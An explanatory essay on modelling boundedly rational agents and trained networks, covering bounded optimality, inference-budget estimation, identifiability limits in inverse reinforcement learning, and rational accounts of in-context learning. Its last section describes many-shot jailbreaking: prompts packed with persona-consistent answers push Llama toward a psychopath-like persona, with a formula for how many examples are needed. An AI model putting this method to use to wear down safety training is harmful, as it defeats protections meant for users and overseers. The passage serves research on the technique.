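Ortega and Braun left the question of how their costs relate to running time and memory for later work. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already proposed a model that starts from the machine. They point out that a perfectly rational agent would have to take the best action at every instant, which no real machine can do because calculation takes time. A chess program that searches for the perfect move may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on the clock.

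One response is to let the agent work out how much thought each move deserves. But this calculation takes time too, and is often harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single moves. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, **E**)

Here L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs that the machine M can run, and V is a program's average score over a range of environments **E**, weighted by the probability of each environment. Given the machine, the environments and a way of scoring what happens in them, the model predicts that the agent will do whatever the highest-scoring program in L<sub>M</sub> does, including its mistakes.

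Their main example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In one calculation, it can choose among procedures that take two, five and seven seconds and have average qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine has a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. It runs the five-second procedure if it has six seconds, and the seven-second procedure if it has eight. The model therefore predicts that quality will jump when the deadline reaches seven seconds, whereas someone who modelled extra time as a gradual rise in β would expect steady improvement.

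The forecast changes when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds, and an unfinished procedure is worth nothing. The seven-second procedure finishes in time for 30% of letters and scores 0.21 on average. The five-second procedure finishes in time for half of them and scores 0.25, so the best program gives up some accuracy to finish sooner.

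For most tasks, nobody can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any of about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> programs. They could not say which of these would be best at tournament chess. Bounded optimality therefore gives a usable forecast only if the problem is small, or if there is reason to think that some process has already found a nearly optimal program. Training might be such a process, since it searches for good weights for a fixed architecture, and some researchers make predictions about trained networks by working out the best solution to their training task. But training may not find the best solution the architecture allows.

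The definition also covers only average performance over the given environments. A program that handles a rare case well might be slower on all the common ones, so the best program may handle the rare case badly. If the mix of environments changes, a different program may become the best, but the agent will keep running the old one until someone retrains it.

### Paying for each extra look

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which applies a similar idea to the human mind. A researcher starts with a problem a person has to solve, then lists the procedures the person's mind might use and how much time and effort each takes. The researcher works out which procedure best balances results against time and effort, and compares the choices it would produce with what people do. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions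 about the procedures or the time and effort they take.

The same steps apply to the shopping agent that looks at tickets at random. The expected value of the ticket it buys is 0.60 after one look, 0.82 after two, 0.91 after three, 0.95 after four and 0.97 after five. If each look reduces the agent's payoff by 0.03, a fourth look is worthwhile but a fifth isn't. The forecast is that the agent will look four times and buy the best ticket about 80% of the time. If the website then slows down and each look reduces the payoff by 0.05, the agent should stop after three looks and buy the best ticket about 70% of the time.

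A researcher can make the second forecast before seeing any purchases on the slower website. This is an advantage over a Boltzmann model with β estimated from earlier purchases, because nothing in that model links β to website speed. But the forecast depends on the assumed procedures and the resources they use. A researcher who chooses these assumptions after seeing the purchases can make almost any behaviour look like a sensible use of limited resources. It is safer to measure resource use separately, for instance by timing page loads.

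### Inferring how far an agent plans

An agent's inference budget is the amount of computation it uses before it acts. An observer often doesn't know this budget in advance. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a way to estimate it from the agent's behaviour.

They use an agent in a maze to show why a model needs to account for limited planning. When the agent can easily find its way to both an orange star and a blue star, it goes to the orange one. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is the same length but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A Boltzmann model based on the true value of each move can't explain the change, because the values are the same in both mazes. It might wrongly suggest that the agent had come to prefer blue. A model of an agent that only looks a few moves ahead can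 explain both choices.

The method works as follows:

1. The observer picks a planning algorithm that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point with a usable one.
2. The observer runs the algorithm on the situations the agent faced, assuming some goal, and records what it would choose at each depth. This takes no longer than the deepest run, because a planner that reaches depth 20 has already passed through the other 19.
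3. The observer compares these choices with the agent's actual ones, and adjusts the assumed goal and the probability of each depth together until the actual choices become as likely as possible.
4. For a new situation, the observer runs the planner again and weights its choice at each depth by the probability that the agent stops there.

In symbols, the forecast is P(a) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d) P(a | goal, d), where d is the depth. Suppose an agent takes the better path in 90% of mazes where a planner needs four steps to find it, but only 20% of those where it needs eight. If the agent always follows the planner, about 90% of its budgets are at least four steps and 20% are at least eight. In a maze that requires six steps, it should take the better path between 20% and 90% of the time, and mazes of other depths would narrow the range. (Whether an agent's choices are enough to pin down both its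 goal and its budget is a separate problem.)

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, five simulated agents, planning 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, looked for the exit they valued most in a maze with five exits. The budget model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its estimates of β were much the same for all five agents. But the researchers had generated the agents' moves with the budget model itself, so the test shows only that the method can recover a budget when its assumptions are true. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, since guessing one of the four directions at random would be right 25% of the time.

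The communication task used records of 948 games between pairs of people, with 46,994 rounds in total. Both players saw three colours, and the speaker had to describe one of them so that the listener would pick it. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch was even more purple. To choose such a word, the speaker has to think about how a listener would interpret it. The inference budget was the number of steps of this reasoning.

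The two models were about equally good at identifying the intended colour from the speaker's words. With players grouped by skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With games grouped by difficulty, the budget model did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. A model that used only the literal meaning of the words scored 83.3%, so neither improved on it by much. MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* reported that the budget method matched or beat the alternative in every experiment, which slightly overstates its performance given the result by difficulty.

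The estimated budgets were more informative than the accuracy. The model treated the weakest pairs of players as entirely literal speakers, and the stronger pairs as a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who thought about the listener. With the games grouped by difficulty, this extra reasoning appeared only in the hardest ones. The Boltzmann model's estimates of β showed no comparably clear pattern.

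For the chess task, the researchers used games people had played on the website Lichess. They trained a neural network on about six million moves to suggest likely human moves and judge positions, then combined it with a search that explores possible continuations. The inference budget was the number of positions the search added before choosing a move. In this test, the rival model used the same kind of search, rather than a Boltzmann model, but varied how strongly the search favoured the network's first suggestions.

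With the players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves, the rival model 43.77%, a search with the same fixed budget for everyone 43.64%, and the network without any search 42.06%. The budget model was also slightly ahead with the games grouped by the opponent's rating or by the time allowed. These gains are small, and with about 12,000 test moves, each percentage has a sampling error of roughly half a point, although comparing two models on the same moves is more precise. Most of the improvement over the plain network came from adding a search rather than from estimating a budget for each group.

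The estimated budgets again varied sensibly. They were larger for stronger players, for players who faced stronger opponents, and for games with more time (from under 30 seconds to over 25 minutes). This supports the idea that the budget measures something like the amount of planning. But its unit is a step of the researchers' search algorithm, and people may not search in the same way. A budget of 100 steps means that a person's moves resemble the algorithm's after 100 steps, not that the person considered 100 positions.

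The colour and chess data came from people, and the maze agents followed a planner the researchers had written, so none of the three tests shows how well the method predicts a learned agent. MIT News describes the method as a way to model both humans and machines, and reports that the researchers want to apply it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

Learned agents would allow a stricter test than people do, because an experimenter can often set their true budget, for example by limiting how many positions a chess program searches or how much a language model writes before it answers. The experimenter could estimate budgets from the agent's choices at several limits, check that the estimates rise with the true budgets, and then predict the agent's choices at a new limit. A chess network that picks its move without search would be a useful comparison, because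 it does the same amount of arithmetic for every move. If the method gave it a larger budget in some positions than in others, the estimate would reflect how good its moves were rather than how much it had computed.

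## Can an observer tell an agent's goals from its limits?

An observer can't separate an agent's goals from its limits using behaviour alone. Any estimate of the goals depends on an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong estimate. In the maze test by Jacob and colleagues, the budget method estimated the agents' goals less accurately than their budgets, even though its assumptions about how they planned were correct. The researchers attributed its wrong predictions to errors in estimating how much the agents valued each exit, although the agents also moved partly at random, which no method could have predicted.

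### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goal from its actions. It usually represents the goal as a reward function, R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds a planner, p, which stands for everything between the goal and the behaviour, such as skill, bias and forgetfulness. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit an agent with policy π if p(R) = π.

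Suppose a shopping agent buys a 95-dollar ticket although there is an 80-dollar one further down the list. The natural explanation is that it wants to save money but stops looking too soon. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that fit this policy, or any other, perfectly:

- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and a perfect planner always takes the action with the highest reward. On this account, the agent wanted the 95-dollar ticket.
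- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and a perverse planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. The agent wanted anything except the 95-dollar ticket.
- The reward is 0 for everything, and an indifferent planner produces the same policy whatever the reward. The agent wanted nothing.

The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it produces the same policy whether the agent prefers cheap tickets or expensive ones. Any reward is therefore compatible with any policy. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

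A common response to this kind of problem is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes only a few more instructions, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few instructions can also turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. Those three are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be, and the intended pair cannot be much simpler than they are.

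Armstrong and Mindermann expect the intended pair to be more complex, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short post about the theorem, summarises the idea by saying that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of the intended pair.

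The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward fit an agent's behaviour, so do the opposite reward and the same planner modified to reverse any reward it receives. The reversal adds very few instructions, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that tries to save money and often succeeds from one that tries to waste money and often fails.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name, but they would have to know the pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

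The theorem is a bigger problem for someone who wants to help an agent than for someone who wants to predict it. The money-saver and the failed money-waster behave identically in every situation, so a forecaster can use either description, but a helper who chose the wrong one would try to waste the agent's money. The three artificial pairs only restate the policy, so an observer who has seen part of it can't use them to predict the rest. Forecasters have more trouble when two plausible accounts fit everything the agent has done but lead to different predictions about what it will do next.

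### The walk to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She sets off along the shortest route to the café, which passes the farther doughnut shop, and ends up eating there. An observer has to work out whether she wanted doughnuts or gave in to temptation.

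The temptation account relies on hyperbolic discounting, a model in which a reward d steps away is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. People who discount this way may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Suppose that a meal at the café is worth 20 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 12, k is 1 and each step is one block. The values change as she walks:

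| Place | Value at the start | Value at the corner by the farther shop |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 20/12 = 1.67 (11 blocks) | 20/4 = 5 (3 blocks) |
| Nearer doughnut shop | 12/9 = 1.33 (8 blocks) | 12/17 = 0.71 (16 blocks) |
| Farther doughnut shop | 12/10 = 1.20 (9 blocks) | 12/2 = 6 (1 block) |

At the start, the café is the most attractive option, so Alice heads for it. She doesn't foresee that the doughnut shop will be more attractive once she is standing next to it.

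The other account is that Alice wanted doughnuts all along. She may have skipped the nearer shop because she didn't know it was open, or because she likes the farther one better. People in Evans and colleagues' experiments suggested both explanations. In either case, she took the best route to the farther shop, which is the same as the route to the café until the last corner.

As long as the streets stay the same, both accounts predict the same walk every day, so watching more walks won't tell an observer which account is right. Suppose the city opens a new street that leads to the café in ten blocks without passing a doughnut shop. If Alice's problem was temptation, she will take the new street and eat at the café. If she wanted doughnuts, she will ignore the new street and go to the same shop as before.

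Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, who has similar preferences but knows she would give in. She takes a longer route to the café to avoid the farther doughnut shop. If this route is 13 blocks long, the café is worth 20/14 = 1.43 to her at the start, which is more than either doughnut shop. If the longer route closes, Beth will go to the nearer doughnut shop, because she knows she would never get past the farther one. She could resist if the café were worth more than 24 to her. Someone who had only seen her eat at the café might think her tastes had changed.

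The program calculates how probable different combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given the walks. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same walks agreed. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as a random error. Because the agent was invented, the test shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and both figures are close to an even split.

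What people already knew about the walker also affected their explanations. Those who had seen her go to the café before, and knew that she had accurate information about the town, rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk. People without this background more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. (False beliefs are a third unknown, alongside goals and limits, and they raise problems of their own.)

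### When the model of mistakes is wrong

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent either acts perfectly or makes random mistakes, usually according to the Boltzmann formula. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming Boltzmann rationality led to much worse inferences about an agent's goals when the agent had some other bias. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias made much better inferences, even with the wrong figure for its strength.

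Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the model of an agent's behaviour can distort the inferred reward. In the worst case, when actions can vary continuously, as with steering, there is always a possible agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, yet leads the observer to infer a reward with more than half the largest possible squared error. They constructed such an agent by changing the probabilities of exactly those actions that the observer had recorded. They considered this unlikely to happen in practice.

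Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. Under a certain condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the agent's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The condition is roughly that if an agent already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes it switch to vanilla. They found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

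In their experiments, better models of the agent did lead to better inferences. One used a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. Many crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then tried to infer the pad's position from the imitator's play. An observer who assumed near-perfect play did worst, and the estimates improved as the assumed behaviour came closer to the imitator's. But the unknown reward in each experiment was a single number, such as the pad's position, so these were relatively easy cases.

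*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the observer's model are harmless. An observer who assumes a perfect agent can be misled by any departure from perfection, but one who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still find a reward with the right optimal behaviour, as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other. This covers many kinds of random mistake, but not Alice's if she is giving in to temptation, because she regularly makes the wrong choice at the same corner.

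Neither assumption protects an observer who is wrong about how the agent discounts future rewards or how its actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a tiny error in either can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose an agent values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its full value. Its goal might include a bonus of 9,000 for entering a corridor and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it on the next step. The agent discounts the penalty to 9,000, so the two cancel out, and no observer can tell from its behaviour whether they are part of its goal. If the discount were 0.901, the penalty would count as 9,010, and the agent would lose 10 by using the corridor. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together would increase the loss. An observer who wrongly assumes a discount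 of 0.901 therefore sees a large difference between the goal with the bonus and penalty and the goal without them. Since both goals produce the same behaviour in the real agent, the observer will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

This is a worst case, and few agents are likely to have goals with huge rewards that almost exactly cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out some rewards in advance. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, since two rewards can be numerically close and still favour very different behaviour. The encouraging result therefore guarantees less about what an agent will do than it seems to.

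### Getting more out of behaviour

An observer who only wants to predict Alice's next walk through the same streets doesn't need to know why she eats doughnuts. Skalse and Abate's results support this. Under the standard models, uncertainty about the reward does no harm as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where they inferred it. But Skalse and Abate also proved that the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to carry over to an environment where actions have different effects. It is therefore reasonable to ignore the split between goals and limits in familiar conditions, but risky to do so in new ones.

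An observer can make progress by assuming that the agent is at least fairly competent. This rules out an agent that wants to waste money but keeps saving it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions may work, and hope that a few minimal ones will be enough. They argue that people must already share some, because people often agree about what others want. A learned agent's training objective is some evidence of its goal but not proof, because the two can differ, as human goals differ from what evolution selected for.

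Alice is fairly competent on both accounts, so to choose between them the observer needs a more specific assumption about the mistakes she might make, and then a situation where the accounts predict different behaviour, such as the new street. Watching an agent in several environments can narrow down its goal if the observer knows how the agent chooses, as Skalse and Abate report from work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues. Without an assumption about the planner, more environments don't help, because the artificial pairs can fit the agent's behaviour in all of them.

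In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help to tell which explanation is right, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

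Difficult decisions can also be more informative than easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no choices made under uncertainty, where the agent's goal is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose an agent blocks payments that might be fraudulent. If every payment is obviously honest or obviously fraudulent, an observer can't learn the trade-off from the agent's choices. But if the agent starts blocking payments when the chance of fraud reaches 20%, it is acting as though a missed fraud were four times as bad as a blocked honest payment. The paper also gives conditions under which an observer can identify the exact trade-off even if the agent doesn't decide optimally. The observer can then predict what the agent will do if fraud becomes more common, provided the agent still judges the chances as it did before.

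Another approach is to study several agents that share the same limits. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks but, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. It should be easier with learned agents, because an experimenter can run many copies of the same network and give them different goals. For example, the experimenter could tell copies of the shopping agent to find the cheapest ticket, whatever the airline. If they still miss the 80-dollar ticket and buy the 95-dollar one, the original purchase was probably a mistake. If they find the 80-dollar ticket, the original agent may have had another reason for its choice.

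Knowledge of the agent's limits gained this way is useful on a new website only if those limits stay the same when the goal changes. A language model might read the whole list when a user asks for the cheapest ticket, but stop at the first reasonable offer when the user just asks for a ticket. The experimenter should therefore test the copies with several goals and check that they make the same kinds of mistake each time.

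## How well does rational analysis predict trained networks?

Rational analysis predicts a learner's behaviour by finding the best solution to its task within its computational limits. The cognitive scientist John Anderson introduced it to explain human behaviour, and resource-rational analysis applies the same idea to the computation that thinking requires. Researchers have since used it to predict the behaviour of small networks very accurately when they knew all the training data and the strategies a network might learn. The evidence for large language models is less direct.

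### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

The prediction that GPT-4 would count letters better when the answer is a common number comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). "Autoregression" means predicting the next token from the ones before it. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared as *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from the problem a language model is trained to solve, which depends on the training task, the training data and the network's architecture. From this they predicted that models would do better when the answer is probable and when the task is common. The models they tested were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a probable sequence. They were also better at the common task of forming acronyms from the first letter of each word than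 at the rarer task of using the second letter.

OpenAI's o1 was a harder case because OpenAI had also trained it to solve problems by reasoning at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version from September 2024. When decoding a simple cipher, o1 was right 47% of the time for the least probable messages and 92% for the most probable. It often did better than earlier models, but like them it was more accurate when the message was more probable.

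The difference between common and rare tasks was much smaller. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on both. Its scores were so high that they could have hidden a difference, so the researchers made the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at undoing a shift of 13 letters, which is common online, than a shift of 12, except when the message was very probable.

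o1's reasoning is hidden, but OpenAI reports how many tokens it takes. On the acronym task, o1 was right 100% of the time with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. Token counts don't always show which version of a task is rarer, since they were almost the same for the common and rare versions of three of the five tasks.

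These figures are from an old model, and newer agents may avoid such errors altogether. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model might overcome the problem if a component that doesn't rely on probability, such as one that runs Python code, did part of the work. If an agent writes a correct program to decode the cipher, the probability of the message shouldn't matter.

The argument also has a weakness, because McCoy and colleagues' account was compatible with a wide range of results. Before the test, they pointed out that o1's training in reasoning might make it less sensitive to probability, but that its likely training in next-word prediction might keep it sensitive. Predicting how a network will behave under two opposing influences requires knowing how strong each one is.

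### Two ways to solve the same task

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed a theory of this kind for networks that learn from examples in their input. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three artificial tasks:

- **Urns:** The network sees a series of balls drawn from an urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and has to predict the type of the next ball.
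- **Regression:** The network sees pairs of inputs and outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, plus some noise. The network has to predict the output for a new input.
- **Classification:** The network sees a series of items labelled 0 or 1, then a noisy version of one of them, and has to give its label.

For each task, the researchers randomly generated a set of 4 to 4,096 urns, weightings or labelled items, and trained the network only on examples from that set. The network could do well either by memorising the set and working out which members fit the current examples, or by using a general method that works for any urn, weighting or item.

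Suppose the training set consists of two urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. The network is then given a sequence of 60 red and 40 blue draws. These draws are about 10<sup>12</sup> times as likely to come from the first urn as from the second, so the memorising strategy gives red an 80% chance on the next draw. The generalising strategy allows for every possible mixture. It counts the balls, adds one to each colour's count and predicts red with a probability of 61/102, or about 60%.

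The memorising strategy predicts better on average when the balls come from one of the training urns, because it uses the fact that there are only two possibilities. But if they come from a new urn with 60% red balls, its predictions will stay badly wrong however many balls are drawn.

The strategies are similar in the other tasks. In regression, the memorising strategy looks for the known weightings that best fit the pairs, while the generalising strategy estimates a new weighting with ridge regression, a standard statistical method. In classification, the memorising strategy recalls the label from training and ignores the examples in the prompt, while the generalising strategy copies labels from the items in the prompt that most resemble the final one.

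Wurgaft and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of the two strategies. Networks trained on a few urns memorised them, while those trained on many generalised. Networks trained on an intermediate number often generalised early in training and memorised later, so they got better at handling new urns and then worse. Earlier researchers had found the same effects in other experiments, but some of the earlier explanations relied on a circuit that the network never formed in the urn task.

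It is surprising that these networks generalised at all, because training rewards good predictions on the training set, where the memorising strategy almost always does better.

### Why a network generalises before it memorises

Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation is that networks prefer simple strategies until the data give them enough reason to adopt a more complex one. They treated training as a contest between the memorising strategy, M, and the generalising strategy, G. Bayes' rule gives each strategy a probability based on how simple it is and how well it predicts the training data. The formula for the log odds between them is

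log [P(M) / P(G)] = γN<sup>1−α</sup>ΔL − (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>) log 2

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's average error is on the training data. K<sub>M</sub> and K<sub>G</sub> measure the complexity of the strategies. The researchers estimated α, β and γ from the networks' behaviour. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by P(M) and P(G).

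The first term is the evidence for memorising. For an ideal Bayesian learner, it would grow in proportion to N, because every new example would count as much as the last. But neural networks learn more slowly as training goes on. Their remaining avoidable error after n steps is usually close to a constant divided by n<sup>α</sup>, so the total over N steps grows as N<sup>1−α</sup>. If α is 0.5, four times as much training gives twice as much evidence.

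The second term is the penalty for complexity. Nobody can calculate a strategy's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that implements it) exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the Python code and data for each strategy with four compression programs and taking the smallest result. The memorising strategy gets more complex as the number of training urns grows because it has to store the contents of every urn, whereas the generalising strategy only has to count. The exponent β adjusts for any mismatch between a strategy's compressed size and how hard it is for a Transformer to carry out.

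To see how the terms interact, suppose that α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the complexity penalty is 20. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Amount of training, N | Evidence | Log odds | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −10 | below 0.001 |
| 32,400 | 18 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 48,400 | 22 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 90,000 | 30 | 10 | above 0.999 |

The network generalises at first because the simpler strategy starts with an advantage. It switches to the more complex strategy once the evidence for that strategy outweighs the penalty for its complexity, and most of the switch happens within a fairly short part of training.

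The formula also gives the time of the switch:

N* = [(K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>) log 2 / (γΔL)]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

In the example, doubling the complexity penalty to 40 delays the switch from 40,000 to 160,000. Adding urns reduces ΔL, because a large enough set of urns covers almost every mixture and the two strategies start to give the same predictions. The switch may then require more training than is realistic.

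*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a penalty for complexity. In its model, a learner either recalls a memorised answer or copies one from the prompt, whichever is expected to be more accurate for the current input. Memorised answers are unreliable when the learner has seen few examples of that kind of input, but improve as it sees more. Copied answers are useful from the start, but irrelevant examples in the prompt limit their accuracy. The learner therefore relies on memory for common inputs and on the prompt for rare ones, then switches to memory for the rare ones too as it sees more of them in training. Both accounts predict that a network can stop generalising, but they give different reasons for why it generalises in the first place.

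### How accurate were the predictions?

For each version of a task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks on sets of different sizes and recorded their predictions at many points during training. They estimated α, β and γ from 80% of the combinations of set size and training time, and kept the rest for testing. They did this separately for 72 versions, which differed in network width, prompt length and number of dimensions. An earlier method that fitted the mixture of strategies separately at every point would have needed more than 900 estimates for many of these versions, rather than three.

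The average results were:

| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between P(M) and the network's closeness to memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

An R² of 0.97 means that the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The rank correlation is a weaker measure because it shows only that the formula put the probabilities in nearly the right order. When both strategies give similar predictions, any mixture of them will match the network fairly well. The last column is therefore the most convincing, because it tests whether the formula gets the mixture right, and the researchers had not fitted the formula to those values.

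Removing α, β or γ made the results worse. Without α, the formula predicted that networks would memorise much too soon, and without β, it penalised complexity much too heavily.

The researchers also tested new predictions. The formula implies that a network's progress towards memorising will follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N<sup>1−α</sup>, and that the network's behaviour will change abruptly near the switch. Both happened in the urn networks. The formula also implies that networks trained on very large sets will drift towards memorising, although earlier researchers had claimed that further training would only make them generalise more. Wurgaft and colleagues found that these networks moved closer to both strategies, but faster towards memorising.

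Another prediction was that the time to the switch would grow faster than the number of urns. To test it, the researchers trained one network for 2 million steps on 256 urns and another for 10 million steps on 512. The switching times did grow faster than the number of urns, but the last two observed switches came later than the formula predicted.

The formula also doesn't allow for networks stopping partway towards memorising, which many did when the researchers kept the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) constant. Lowering the rate during training helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, lowering it worked when the rate had taken 500 steps to build up to its initial level, but failed when it had taken 5,000.

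The formula also doesn't cover the start of training, when a network isn't using either strategy. The researchers left out this early period and chose its end by a rule of thumb. In three of the classification experiments, their measure of complexity was about the same for both strategies when there were few items to memorise, although the networks clearly memorised more easily than they generalised. So they multiplied the size of the generalising strategy's code by five in those experiments only. This improved the fit, but they chose the correction after seeing the results, so the improvement doesn't count as a successful prediction.

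### What the method needs to know

The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so a researcher can apply it with behaviour-only access to the network. But they also need to know the training set, the amount of training and the strategies the network might use. They have to write each strategy as a working program to calculate its predictions and complexity. They also need some of the network's predictions to estimate α, β and γ. An outsider who wants to predict a commercial chatbot usually has only the chatbot's predictions.

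A researcher can't assume that the estimates for one network will hold for another. For example, β fell as the networks got wider, so wider networks more readily adopted a complex strategy and memorised more. The pattern was regular enough that a researcher might predict β for another width, but other changes to the network or its training could also affect it.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on new examples from the training set, and left predictions for new urns, weightings and items to later work. This gap is important because anyone using a network on new problems mainly needs to know whether it has memorised or generalised, and the two strategies may work almost equally well on familiar problems. We can reasonably expect a network that the formula classes as memorising to do badly on a new urn, and the networks did get worse on new urns as they began to memorise. But the researchers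 haven't shown that the formula predicts individual answers on new urns as accurately as on familiar ones.

### From urns to Llama

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. The experiments study a chatbot's change from its usual character to a different one. They use sets of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a certain statement. In each set, one answer fits a particular persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Llama normally gives the other answer, but it starts to give the persona's answers if the prompt contains enough earlier questions answered that way. People have used long prompts of this sort to get around a model's safety training, a technique called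 many-shot jailbreaking.

The formula for prompts alone is

log [P(persona) / P(usual character)] = b + γN<sup>1−α</sup>

Now N is the number of examples in the prompt rather than the amount of training, and b is the log odds before any examples. Each example is evidence for the persona, but as in training, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. With no examples, the model then has a 2% chance of giving an answer that fits the persona. The chance rises to 12% with 4 examples, 50% with 16, 88% with 36 and 98% with 64. If b were −8, the model would need 64 examples to reach 50%.

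The change looks sudden mainly on a graph where each step along the axis doubles the number of examples. Still, someone who tried only prompts with up to four examples could easily conclude that the model would never adopt the persona.

Llama's answers followed this kind of curve in all five main sets of questions. Bigelow and colleagues tried up to 128 examples per prompt and averaged the results over 100 random prompts of each length. The law therefore predicts how often a model will take on a persona at a given prompt length, but not what it will do with a particular prompt.

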